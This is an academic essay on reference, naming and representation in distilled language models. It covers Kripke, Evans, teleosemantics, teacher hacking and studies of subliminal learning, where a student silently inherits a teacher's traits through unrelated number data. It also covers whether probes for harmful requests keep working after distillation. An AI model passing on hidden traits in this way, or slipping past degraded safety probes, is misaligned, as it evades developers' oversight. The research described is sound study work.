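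McKinsey (2011), in *Understanding proper names*, draws a stronger conclusion from a similar case. Fred goes on a date with Helen. She then disappears, and her twin sister Ellen secretly takes her place. Fred marries Ellen and calls her "Helen" for thirty years, and by then his use of the name clearly refers to Ellen. McKinsey concludes that Kripke's account applies at best to speakers who depend on others for what a name refers to. Text-only models always depend on others in this way, unlike Varnley's villagers, so they are closer to the speakers Kripke's account fits best.

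Devitt's version also suits models better, because it drops the intention that Kripke required of each borrower. Devitt describes borrowing as largely unconscious, and thinks a speaker can use a name without thinking about the name itself. This supports Koch's suggestion that training can take the place of the intention, although Devitt describes human minds and leaves the details of the process to psychology.

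### A name used mostly by models

Evans later changed his account. In his posthumous 1982 book, he held that a name belongs to a naming practice, which includes the information a community associates with the thing named. Producers can recognise the thing and add information from their own dealings with it. Consumers pick up the name and the information from others. Everyone alive today is a consumer of "Aristotle", but consumers still use the name in the full sense.

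Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, argues that language models are consumers too. They can answer questions about a name's bearer and rephrase or expand the answers, which suggests that they have stored the kind of information a naming practice contains. In early tests, models could also often tell whether a name belonged to a person, a place or an organisation without task-specific training. Evans required users to intend to take part in a particular practice, so Grindrod proposes a version of Evans's account without that requirement.

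Grindrod describes models as "only ever consumers" that depend on human users, as all consumers do. This fits text-only models well. A system that receives images from a camera on Varnley's bridge has a more direct connection to the village, and might count as a producer if it could recognise what they showed.

A naming practice can continue after its producers die, as the one for "Aristotle" has. So "Varnley" wouldn't become empty just because models became nearly its only users. Grindrod allows, however, that influential consumers can change a practice, as when a historian spreads a falsehood about Aristotle. He says that models with enough influence could have a similar effect.

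The risk is greater when no producers are left to object. Aristotle's students could have corrected a false story about him, and scholars can still compare later stories with old texts. If people stop writing about Varnley and models learn only from the output of the latest generation of models, neither kind of correction is possible. New facts, such as the school's closure, can't enter the practice either.

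The villagers would still call their home Varnley, whatever the models wrote. Evans's 1973 theory defines a name relative to a community, so the same word can name the village among its residents and the town among people who know the name only from model-written pages. The two communities would discover the difference when someone from one asked the other for directions. If the villagers moved away and died, the case would be closer to Turnip's, and the outcome would depend on how much they had passed on about the village.

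### Names that never had a referent

Some names have never referred to anything. Sainsbury (2025), in *"Adequate Ideas" and Proper Names*, says that someone who learns a name from a conversation refers to whatever the other speakers referred to, or to nothing if they referred to nothing. If this is also true of models, a student that learns such a name from its teacher also refers to nothing with it, however accurately it copies the teacher's use.

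"Vegetative electron microscopy" is an empty technical term because it sounds like a laboratory method, but no such method exists. *How "Vegetative Electron Microscopy" Ended Up In Our AI* (Abel, 2025) attributes the phrase to a bad scan and a mistranslation, and notes that it appeared in published papers and that language models have repeated it. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Pam, 2025) reposts an article from The Conversation that calls the phrase a "digital fossil", an error that AI systems preserve and reinforce.

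The phrase began with errors in human documents and their digital copies, which are enough to explain how a model could have learned it. People may since have put it into new papers with a model's help, and later models may have learned it from those papers, but it is unclear whether any model has learned it from another model's text. So the phrase is good evidence that models can preserve a human error, but not that successive models have passed one on through their outputs. "Madeigascar" also began as a copying error, but mapmakers and travellers eventually used it as the name of an actual island.

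An empty name can also get a referent later. Suppose a coding model recommends a software package that doesn't exist, other models learn the name from its output, and somebody then registers a real package under that name. On Devitt's theory, the name refers to the package once people use it for that package. On Michaelson's theory, the models' earlier recommendations might count as the start of the practice of using the name. He leaves open whether a practice can begin before anyone is in contact with the thing named, but he prefers to date the modern use of "Madagascar" from Dias, who saw the island. By the same reasoning, the practice would begin with the person who registered the package.

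The old descriptions of a package can still be false after someone registers its name. If the first model described the package as converting dates and the real one does something else, a student that learned the description now has a name that refers to a real package, but false information about what that package does. A developer who installs it on the model's recommendation could get something useless or harmful.

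### Names that a model coins

A model can also invent a name for something that already exists. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, make up a new name for them and describe their life. It described "Marion Starlight", who played an important part in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but no earlier text had used it for him, so the model couldn't have borrowed the reference. In a second test case, a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters and names its parts, so the things named are new too.

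Lederman and Mahowald consider whether human intentions could explain these cases. People's feedback during training is an unlikely explanation, because models trained without it can probably do the same tasks. The prompt writer's intentions don't seem necessary, since a random generator might have produced the same prompt. The most promising explanation is that the name means what a reader would take it to mean, but this may attribute meaning too freely. If frogs evolved to make a sound like "rain" only on nights before rain, listeners could learn about the next day's weather from it, but the croak still wouldn't be the English word.

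Their alternative is that the model itself has intentions. Interpretationism is the philosophical view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well enough. If a model meets this standard, it can name something much as a person can, and a student model can borrow the name.

Evans's idea of a dominant source suggests another explanation. The information attached to "Marion Starlight" comes mostly from Robespierre, through people who wrote about him, whether or not the model intended anything. That alone doesn't make it an established name on Evans's 1973 theory, which also requires a community that uses the name and knows it is in use. But if people took up the name from the model's text, Robespierre would be the obvious candidate for its referent. A student model trained on the same text could then learn a name for him without learning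 that "Marion Starlight" and "Robespierre" name the same man.

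## What a student model takes over from its teacher

A student model can learn a name from its teacher and almost nothing else about the thing named. How much more it learns depends partly on whether training gives it the teacher's probabilities for every word or only the words the teacher wrote.

### Learning from probabilities and learning from text

Distillation on probabilities works one token at a time. The teacher and the student process the same text, and each assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A loss measures the gap between the two sets of probabilities, and training adjusts the student's weights to reduce it. The usual loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which in one common form is

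KL = Σ T(v) log [T(v) / S(v)]

where T(v) is the teacher's probability for token *v*, S(v) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the text so far is "the number of arches in Varnley's bridge is". The teacher gives "five" 80 per cent and "three" 20 per cent, and the student gives each 50 per cent. The divergence is 0.28 bits, and it reaches zero only when the student also gives 80 and 20.

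The other method needs only the teacher's text. The teacher answers a set of questions, and the student trains on the answers as it would on any other text. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) gives the loss for one answer as

L = − Σ log S(rₜ | q, r₁ … rₜ₋₁)

where *q* is the question and rₜ is the answer's *t*-th token. This loss falls as the student makes the teacher's actual words more likely. If the teacher wrote "five", the text doesn't show that it gave "three" one chance in five, and a small sample of answers may miss "three" altogether.

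Distillation on probabilities can lose rare answers too. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) note in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that several methods keep only the teacher's most likely tokens at each position, to save storage or computation. If a method keeps ten, an answer the teacher ranks eleventh is lost. In another variant, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies probabilities for each position in it. This corrects the student on the kind of text it produces, but a student that never writes about Varnley's spring won't learn what the villagers call it.

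Both losses are lowest when the student predicts the teacher's outputs as well as possible, whether or not the village's bridge has five arches.

### A better-informed teacher

A closed lineage can at best preserve what its first model learned from the world, but one round of distillation from a better-informed teacher can give a student facts missing from its own data. Suppose the student's only training text about Varnley is the walker's diary, which doesn't mention the arches, and the teacher has also learned from the gazetteer. A single answer from the teacher can then give the student the number of arches. The student still ends up knowing no more than both models' sources contain together.

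In *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026) tested a two-way version of this. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.2 3B on science questions and another on school mathematics, and gave both the same collection of books. Over eight generations, each copy then trained on some mixture of its original data and text the two models had written. The table shows how badly each model predicted the right answers, so lower numbers are better.

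| | At the start | Original data only | Half synthetic | All synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science model on mathematics | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Mathematics model on science | 3.5 | 3.8 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Science model on science | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Mathematics model on mathematics | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

When half of the training text was synthetic, each model improved on the other's subject and hardly changed on its own subject. Some of the improvement probably comes from learning the format of answers in the other subject, because the measure averages over every token and doesn't separate facts from format.

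The two models' answers to science prompts also became more alike. Their similarity rose from 0.73 to 0.88 (the maximum is 1) over a 15-generation run with half synthetic text. The similarity fell slightly when the models trained only on original data. Agreement between two models is weaker evidence that an answer is right after they have trained on each other's outputs.

A stronger teacher doesn't always help more. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on text that various models wrote without a prompt. The student improved most on its own text and next most on text from Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model from the same family. Text from Qwen3-8B, which is more capable but was trained differently, helped less, and text from a Llama model often did harm. They conclude that this kind of training strengthens abilities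 the student already has. The experiment is a poor test of how facts pass from teacher to student, because nobody asked the source models to write about anything the student didn't know.

When Alemohammad and colleagues trained Pythia models on text the models had generated, the models' ability to reproduce passages from their original training data word for word fell by more than 95 per cent, while their benchmark scores held steady or rose. A model can therefore lose much of the detail of its sources without doing worse on benchmarks.

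### Whether facts pass as easily as style

Early attempts at imitation mostly passed on style. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) examined open models fine-tuned to imitate stronger commercial ones such as ChatGPT. Imitation improved the models' style and instruction following much more than their factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. Human raters had trouble noticing the difference.

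Student models can pick up even the grammar of their teachers' sentences. Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) tried to identify a student's teacher from the student's output in *Who Taught You That?*. Shared phrases alone were an unreliable guide, but students tended to use sequences of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech that resembled their teachers'. Style probably carries over to students partly because it recurs in every answer.

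Synthetic text can pass on facts much better if a model writes it from source documents and covers each fact many times. In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) started with 265 articles and short books, about 1.3 million tokens. Their method, EntiGraph, first has a model list the important items in a document, such as people, places and ideas. The model then takes two or three items at a time and describes how they are related there. For the gazetteer's entry, one such text might connect the bridge with the school, and another the spring with the church. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 455 million tokens this way, about 350 for every token in the sources.

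Yang and colleagues continued pretraining Llama 3 8B on this text and asked it 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the documents. Answering without the documents, the model gained 80 per cent of the accuracy that access to them would have added. Each doubling of the synthetic text raised accuracy by a similar amount, while adding more ordinary rephrasings of the same documents soon stopped helping.

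GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote the training text, was far stronger than the student, so *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026) asks whether the student learned from the documents or from GPT-4 Turbo. Much of the knowledge must have come from the documents, because the questions were about particular stories and articles, and GPT-4 Turbo had the relevant document in its prompt as it wrote. If so, a weaker model should also work as the writer as long as it reads accurately, because it can restate a fact from the document, such as that a bridge has five arches, without already knowing it.

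In a later experiment in the dissertation, Yang and collaborators used no stronger teacher. They trained a text generator on pairs of similar documents from the student's own training corpus, so that it could write one document from the other. Adding the generator's output to the student's training data closed up to 60 per cent of the gap in general text prediction between training on repeated copies of the corpus and training on unlimited new text. This shows that synthetic text can help without a stronger teacher, but the experiment did not measure how many specific facts the student retained.

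### How new facts damage old ones

A teacher that has learned more facts than its student will often produce outputs containing facts new to the student, and training on these can make the student less accurate on facts it had already learned. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 questions it could already answer and 8,000 it couldn't. They tested it on other facts it could recall before fine-tuning. Accuracy on these peaked at 93 per cent, while the model was still learning the question format, and then fell to 78 per cent as it learned the new facts. When the training questions covered only facts the model could already recall, accuracy stayed at about 96 per cent.

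The damage depended on what the new names looked like. After learning that an invented city called Bergadena is in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Learning the same thing about "Loc_fcfb42" had no such effect, and a million new facts about such codes caused almost no forgetting. A student that learns a lot about Varnleigh may therefore be more likely to forget what it knew about Varnley than if Varnleigh had a completely different name.

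Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found a similar effect with invented people. They first taught a model some of these people's birth years, death years, universities and subjects of study. They then fine-tuned it on questions in which all the facts of one kind, such as what each person had studied, were new to it. The model's accuracy on facts of that kind that it already knew fell by more than half. Its accuracy on other kinds of facts also fell, including facts about the real world.

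Dang and colleagues traced much of this to attention, the mechanism by which a model uses earlier tokens to produce the next one. After learning the new facts, the model gave less weight to the person's name in the question. Its answers then depended less on whom the question was about, so they carried less information about that person. Adding a few known facts near the end of training restored much of the attention to names and reduced the errors.

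Neither team used a language model to supply the new facts, but the student's loss doesn't depend on who wrote the answer, so a teacher's text should have the same effect. Distillation can also limit the damage. Kaplan and colleagues froze a copy of the model after one round of training on known facts, then continued training on the full set of questions while penalising divergence from the frozen copy's probabilities. Accuracy on the older facts fell by about 2 percentage points instead of 15, and the model still learned nearly all the new ones. Updating only the attention layers also protected the older facts, but the model then learned only 1 per cent of the new ones.

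### When a closer copy is a worse one

As a student learns to match its teacher more closely, its predictions about the world can get worse, which researchers call teacher hacking. Suppose the teacher has miscounted and gives "three" a probability of 90 per cent and the correct answer, "five", 10 per cent, while the student starts at 50 per cent for each. With training, the student's loss against the teacher falls to zero and its loss on the correct answer rises from 1 bit to 3.3 bits. Over a whole set of villages, a student could first improve by learning what the teacher has right and later get worse by learning its mistakes.

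*Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) analyses a milder case mathematically. The student's error against the teacher keeps falling, but its error against the truth levels off at a point that depends on how wrong the teacher is. A developer who looks only at the distillation loss would not see this plateau. Making the student larger may have little effect, because the limit comes from the teacher.

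Experiments also show that students that match their teachers more closely don't always perform better. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) found that students' probabilities often remain surprisingly far from their teachers', even when the students are large enough to match them exactly, and that getting closer did not always improve performance on new examples. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that in language models, how closely a student's responses resembled its teacher's correlated only weakly with how well it performed.

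Good performance on one test can also hide losses elsewhere. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that developers wrongly assume a student has kept a teacher's ability if it matches the teacher's main score. It proposes that they report what they tested, what the student lost and which losses they accepted. For Varnley, this would require checking the student against the actual bridge or a reliable record of it, because comparing it with the teacher can't reveal an error that both models share.

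### What distillation does to states inside the student

A student model's answers don't show whether its internal states still represent the same things after training. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested whether they do for one property, whether a request is harmful. The study used four base models and the reasoning models DeepSeek made from them by fine-tuning on 800,000 samples curated with its stronger model, R1.

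Tsatsos trained a probe on each base model's internal states using 450 requests. Many of them, both harmful and safe, contained alarming words, as in the safe request "How can I kill a Python process?" Tsatsos then applied the same probe to the corresponding distilled model without retraining it. The main score was the chance that the probe rates a random unsafe request above a random safe one, so guessing would score 0.5.

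After distillation, the direction separating unsafe from safe requests had rotated by 30 to 35 degrees. But the probes' scores, which were between 0.88 and 0.93 on the base models, changed by at most 0.011. A probe can still work after such a rotation because it measures only how far a state lies along one direction. With a 30-degree rotation and no other change, a probe would keep about 87 per cent of the separation between safe and unsafe requests, and the actual probes kept between 88 and 98 per cent.

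The probes partly detected whether a request sounded harmful. In a second set of requests, probes trained on the base models flagged 29 to 42 per cent of the harmless requests that sounded dangerous, and the same probes flagged 38 to 68 per cent when applied to the distilled models. A fixed threshold can therefore become less reliable after distillation even when the ranking of requests barely changes.

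This is good evidence that an existing representation can remain usable after heavy training on another model's text. It doesn't show that the student got the representation from R1. Each student began with its base model's weights, and the probe already worked on that base model before distillation, so the representation came from the student's own earlier training.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

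A teacher's text can also change a student in ways unrelated to the text's meaning. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher to love cats and have it continue lists of numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything other than numbers and fine-tune a student on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student then answers "cat" more often than it did before fine-tuning.

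Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical explanation for a teacher and student that start with the same weights. Let Δ be the small change that training made to the teacher's weights, and let J describe how each output responds to each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

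Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖²

which is never negative. The step therefore moves the student towards the teacher whenever the outputs reflect the teacher's change at all, whatever they are about. As *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out, this guarantee covers only the first step near the shared starting point, and real training takes many steps.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes the same effect in image classifiers. The teacher learns to recognise handwritten digits and has extra "ghost" outputs that play no part in that task. A student with the same initial weights learns to copy only the ghost outputs, on images of random noise. Its training data contains no digits or labels, but it still gains some of the teacher's ability to recognise digits.

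In language models, the effect often depends on narrow conditions. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they updated all the weights of a Qwen model instead of a small added set (a LoRA adapter). It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of each conversation. In one test, a student whose teacher favoured wolves mentioned them in 50 per cent of its answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training, but in only 13 per cent when there was no system prompt. The original model mentioned wolves in 9 per cent of its answers.

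Shared initial weights help a great deal but aren't necessary. Tang and colleagues varied what the teacher and student had in common, using small Pythia models and several animals. They counted how often a student gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did.

| What differs between teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
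|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both | 19% | 0.8 points |

Updating all the weights also produced some transfer. Many of the strongest results between different models came from long training that damaged the student's general language ability, so the effect may be weaker in ordinary distillation.

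When the student learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its numbers, using the same model for both gave no consistent advantage. The text contained no animal names, but the teacher still gave every animal name a probability at each position, which a developer who filters only the text would miss. Removing those names from the loss sharply reduced the transfer.

A student often takes over only a vague version of its teacher's preference. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, used teachers that either loved or hated cats. When asked which animal they loved, students of the cat-loving teacher named a cat 42 per cent of the time and students of the cat-hating teacher 39 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for the original model. The students had picked up the topic but mostly not the attitude. Attitude did matter for the colour crimson,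 which students of a loving teacher named as their favourite 65 per cent of the time and students of a hating teacher 3 per cent. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students also come to favour animals, cities or colours similar to the teacher's favourite, sometimes more strongly than the favourite itself.

The change also affects the student's internal states. Amjith and colleagues used a model that processes text and images, and trained its students only on numbers. In 53 of 56 students, the representations of unrelated images moved towards those of the teacher's topic. In a student of a teacher with a preference for cats, for example, a picture of a cloud produced a state slightly closer to the one pictures of cats produce.

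None of this requires a change in what any word refers to. The student's word "cat" got its referent in pretraining. The numbers carry information about the teacher, because a teacher with a different favourite animal would have written slightly different numbers, but they carry no information about cats. Subliminal learning therefore shows that a student can inherit something from its teacher without learning more about the things its words refer to.

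These experiments mostly tested preferences, and an isolated fact may be much harder to pass on this way. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that an instruction such as "You love cats" acts largely like one fixed vector added to the teacher's internal states, and that the student learns a similar vector. The student did not pick up instructions that a single vector could not approximate. A liking for cats can affect a model's states whatever it is writing, but the number of arches in Varnley's bridge matters only when the text is about that bridge, so it would probably have little effect on a list of numbers.

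## Whether training selects states that track the world or only the teacher

Kripke and Evans explained what a name refers to in terms of the people who use it. Nobody uses the patterns of numbers inside a model as names, so a theory of what those patterns stand for needs a different basis.

Suppose a student model learned about some villages only by copying a teacher, and a probe finds a state in the student that differs between villages on the east and west banks of a river. The state could be about which bank a village is on, or about what the teacher writes when asked. The two are hard to tell apart as long as the teacher is right.

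### How a frog's state comes to be about flies

Teleosemantics is a family of theories on which a state represents whatever it has the function of carrying information about. A state's function comes from its history. For example, hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but their function is to pump, because hearts still exist only because pumping kept earlier animals alive.

When a small dark thing flies past a frog, a state in its brain changes and its tongue shoots out. Earlier frogs with this reaction caught flies and left more offspring, so the state has the function of signalling flies. If someone flicks a pellet past the frog, the state still represents a fly, so it misrepresents what is there.

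The frog reacts to any small dark flying thing, so it may seem arbitrary to say that its internal state is about flies. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, answers this with an account by the philosopher Nicholas Shea. The reaction persisted because the small dark things were usually flies, which are nutritious. This suggests a test for other cases, which is to ask which of two features selection would have favored responding to if they had not occurred together. For the frog, the answer is flies, because frogs that snapped only at inedible specks would have starved.

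Shea also counts learning from feedback as a kind of selection, because it strengthens some dispositions and weakens others. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) points out that what language models represent would be hard to explain with a theory that relied on evolution alone, since these models are highly organised but did not evolve biologically.

### Two conditions for a language model

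In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some language models can satisfy this kind of theory even though they learn only from text. The published version (2026) sets two conditions for a state to be about something outside language, regardless of how people interpret it. The state must have a suitable causal and informational connection to the thing, and a history of selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information.

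A representation's connection to the world can be indirect. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because others have told them about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard a language model as another link in such a chain of testimony. A student model that learns from a teacher adds one more link. Less information may reach the student, but the extra link doesn't by itself break the connection.

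The condition about selection is harder to meet, because a model can predict a text correctly even if the text is false. Coelho Mollo and Millière base their main argument on fine-tuning. Usually, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its scores guide further training of the language model. Suppose one answer gives Varnley's bridge five arches and another gives it three. Someone checks a photograph and prefers "five", and training strengthens whatever states led to that answer. In a 2026 commentary on their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that such states persist because they carry information that matters for success, and success here depends on how the world is.

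Grindrod objects that fine-tuning contributes little to what makes models impressive, so it would be odd if it determined whether their states represent anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive and having states that represent things are separate matters, since many simple animals have such states and a system could produce impressive text without them.

They also argue, more tentatively, that learning to predict text is sometimes enough to produce states that track the world. A model that learns to predict legal moves in a board game may develop states that track the pieces, because information about their positions helps it predict the next move. Researchers have found such states in models trained on board games, and the states affect which moves the models predict.

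On this account, a model's weights alone don't determine what its states are about. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained model whose random weights happen to be identical to those of a fully trained one. Both models would produce the same text, but the untrained model's states would represent nothing, because nothing had selected them. Even brief fine-tuning would start to give them functions.

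### A student that learns only to match its teacher

The following discussion extends Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions to a student that starts with random weights and trains only to reproduce a teacher's outputs. Its conclusions are inferences from those conditions, not claims that Coelho Mollo and Millière make.

The student can easily meet the condition about information, because if the teacher is right about most villages, a state that predicts the teacher's answers also varies with the true bank. It is harder to establish whether training selected that state because it tracks the true bank or only because it predicts the teacher's answers.

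One reason to think the state tracks the teacher is that the student's loss rewards matching the teacher whether or not the teacher is right. Snapping at an inedible speck never fed a frog, but if the teacher had put Varnley on the wrong bank, training would just as readily have strengthened a state that produced that answer. Williams makes a similar point about ordinary pretraining, which rewards probable continuations even when they are false.

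The student's state may track the world because of how the teacher was trained. Suppose raters rewarded the teacher for accuracy during fine-tuning. They rewarded "east" because the village is on the east bank, so the teacher learned to give that answer, and the student's state persists because it leads to the same answer.

A clock can also get its function indirectly. Suppose the sexton sets Varnley's church clock every week by the station clock. If the station clock is ten minutes slow, the church clock will be slow too, and people will say it shows the wrong time, not that it correctly shows the station clock's time. Developers likewise choose a teacher because it is usually right, and they may discard students that do badly on tests of fact, but those tests are unlikely to include a question about Varnley. The church clock's function also comes from what the sexton wants it for, so it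 has a different kind of explanation from the frog's.

Training is more likely to select states that track only the teacher when the facts are isolated, because the student would have trained just as well if the teacher's answer had been false. States that help with many answers may also track the world. A student that has to match answers about thousands of places might do so most efficiently with an internal layout of the region that is close to the real one, just as tracking the pieces on a board helps a model predict legal moves. Training would then favour that layout partly because the region is actually laid out that way.

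Either way, the training text limits which differences the student's states can track. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the world as a set of possible states and groups together those that give every next word the same probability in every context. A model can't learn from text to tell apart the world states within a group. The student learns from the teacher's text, so if the teacher describes Varnley the same way whether its school is open or closed, the student can't learn the difference from that text.

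The same paper counts cultural facts as part of the world that models track, and notes that models help create some of them. What the teacher writes about Varnley is one such fact. A student that tracks only the teacher therefore still tracks something real, but it tracks the teacher's writing about the village rather than the village itself.

### Where the teacher and the world disagree

If the teacher wrongly says that a bridge has three arches, a student that has learned this answer will also say three. The view that the student's states track the world and the view that they track only the teacher both predict this, but the student has made a mistake only on the first view.

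Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and that most people keep writing "Warsaw" for a while. A model that answers "Warsaw" is then wrong if its task is to name the capital, but right if its task is to predict what people write. Similarly, a student's outdated answer about the school is wrong if its states track the village, but right if they track the teacher.

A student that tracks the teacher's outputs and one that tracks the banks can answer new questions differently. Suppose the river runs from north to south, and the teacher tends to put any village whose name ends in "-leigh" on the east bank. Someone asks the student about Harleigh, a village new to it, and mentions that people there watch the sun rise over the river. The river must be to their east, so Harleigh is on the west bank. A student that tracks the banks should use the clue and answer "west",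 while one that tracks the teacher's outputs should answer "east", as the teacher would.

An answer of "east" wouldn't show that the student tracks only the teacher, however. The student might represent the true bank internally and then adjust its answer to fit the teacher's habit. Williams raises this possibility for a model that imitates someone who knows little geography. The model might start from the real capital and then change it to a likely mistake.

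Williams proposes an experiment that could detect this. Researchers would move a model's internal states closer to the real layout of a subject and, separately, closer to the layout that word statistics suggest, then compare how much each change improved the model's performance. For the student, they could compare the real layout with the one that the teacher's answers imply, and measure performance by how closely the student matches the teacher, since training rewarded that match. If the real layout still helped more, the student would be using information about the world to predict its teacher.

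### Why a matching structure doesn't fix a referent

If the student contained an accurate map of the region, the map might seem to be about the region. Philosophers call this kind of match a structural correspondence, meaning that internal states pair up with outside things so that the relations among the states mirror the relations among the things. Researchers have found several in language models. For example, words for similar colours tend to produce similar internal states.

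Such matches are too easy to find. Suppose Varnley and four other villages lie along the river at 0, 2, 3, 5 and 9 kilometres from the first, and five states in the student lie along a line with the same spacing. The states also match five villages with that spacing on another river, and five cakes that cost £1, £3, £4, £6 and £10, so the spacing alone can't make the states about Varnley and its neighbours.

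Williams also points out that a model's states may match the world as a side effect. The model may rely on a match between its states and the statistics of text, which resemble the world because people write about it. A student model may instead rely on a match with its teacher's answers, which have a structure of their own.

Williams therefore requires that a system exploit the match. The relations among its states must affect its processing, and its success must depend on how closely those relations match the thing they are supposed to represent. He describes two experiments that provide some of the evidence.

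Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found a vector that a model added when it turned "Poland" into "Warsaw". Adding the same vector in other prompts often made the right capital more likely, such as Beijing for China, but had no effect in 37 per cent of cases. This suggests that relations between the model's internal states affect its output. It doesn't show whether those states match the countries and capitals themselves or only how people use their names.

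Chen and colleagues moved models' states for cities away from those a probe associated with the cities' real coordinates. The models then became much worse at naming each city's country. Williams notes that the experiment didn't test the rival explanation based on word statistics. Chen and colleagues also scored the answers by whether they were true, although training had rewarded these models only for predicting text.

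A structural account therefore still needs a way to decide what a model's task is, and Williams uses training history to do so. If two students with the same internal map had different training histories, their maps could be about different things.

### Whether the selection belongs to the model

Some critics doubt that even fine-tuning makes a model's states represent the world. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that states in pretrained models represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs. If a rater wrongly believes that the bridge has three arches, training rewards the answer "three" and so selects for states that track the rater's belief rather than the bridge.

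This objection is strong when raters rely on what they already believe, but weaker when they check a photograph, because the reward then depends on what the bridge looks like. The paper also argues that a model's states don't have to be about the world for the model to have abilities that matter there, at least when the ability is understanding.

Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, argues that teleosemantics gets its force from cases in which the animal that represents the world also bears the consequences of error, such as a frog that goes hungry when it misjudges flies. A language model's training instead selects outputs that satisfy human raters. The raters' judgements depend on their own experience of the world, so Cojocariu concludes that the model's selection history is connected to the world only through them.

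He also distinguishes between causing a state in the past and controlling it now. The frog's state switches off when the fly is gone. Fires are distant causes of a model's states about fire, but no fire controls those states. Cojocariu compares a language model to a map drawn from other maps, which can be accurate even if its maker has never visited the place. By the same comparison, a student model trained on that model's outputs is like a map copied from that map.

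This objection applies to the teacher as much as to the student, since neither has had any contact with Varnley. Distillation adds another step to the borrowing but doesn't introduce it. Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that people also learn about uranium from others, but in their commentary they accept that complete dependence on others makes models substantially different from living things.

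Cojocariu imagines settlers on Mars who bring a language model from Earth. For them, "outside" soon suggests a deadly vacuum, but the model still recommends stepping outside for fresh air. The example shows that a model can give dangerously false answers when its surroundings change and its training text doesn't. But the model's states could still be about Earth, just as a map of Earth still depicts Earth when someone takes it to Mars.

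### Functions that come from use

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference abstract, proposes to base a model's functions on what people design, deploy or use it for, instead of on its history. A component's function is then whatever it does to help the model with that job, even if nobody knows how the component works. For example, Roman concrete lasts unusually long in seawater because minerals form plate-like structures inside it. The Romans knew nothing about these structures, but on this proposal the minerals still had the function of forming them.

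This view fits the church clock well. If people use a student to answer factual questions, a state that helps by carrying information about river banks represents the banks, even if training rewarded only matching the teacher. According to the abstract, such functions suit researchers who study the insides of models, because they usually want to explain how a model performs the task people use it for now.

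The drawback is that a change in how a state is used can change what it is about. Developers sometimes speed up a large model by having a small one predict what the large one will write next. If a developer used the student this way, its states would have the function of tracking the teacher's outputs, even though its weights hadn't changed. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar result odd when they considered two identical models with different purposes. It is less odd for internal parts, since the same magnet can have one function in a compass and another on a fridge door.

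Isolated errors are also a problem for a view based on use. If a state has only ever led to wrong answers about how many arches a bridge has, it has never helped anyone learn about the bridge, so it is unclear why its function would be to represent the bridge.

### Three students compared

Suppose people use three student models to answer factual questions. The first trains on everything its teacher writes. The second trains only on the teacher's statements that agree with a reliable record. The third learns from rewards that depend on the results of tests or experiments, such as whether a program runs or a material breaks under a load. The table shows what each account most likely implies about what the students' states track. These entries are again inferences.

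| Account | Raw teacher text | Checked teacher text | Reward from tests or experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | Mostly the teacher's text, with exceptions for broad regularities | The world, for facts the check covers | The world, where it affects the reward |
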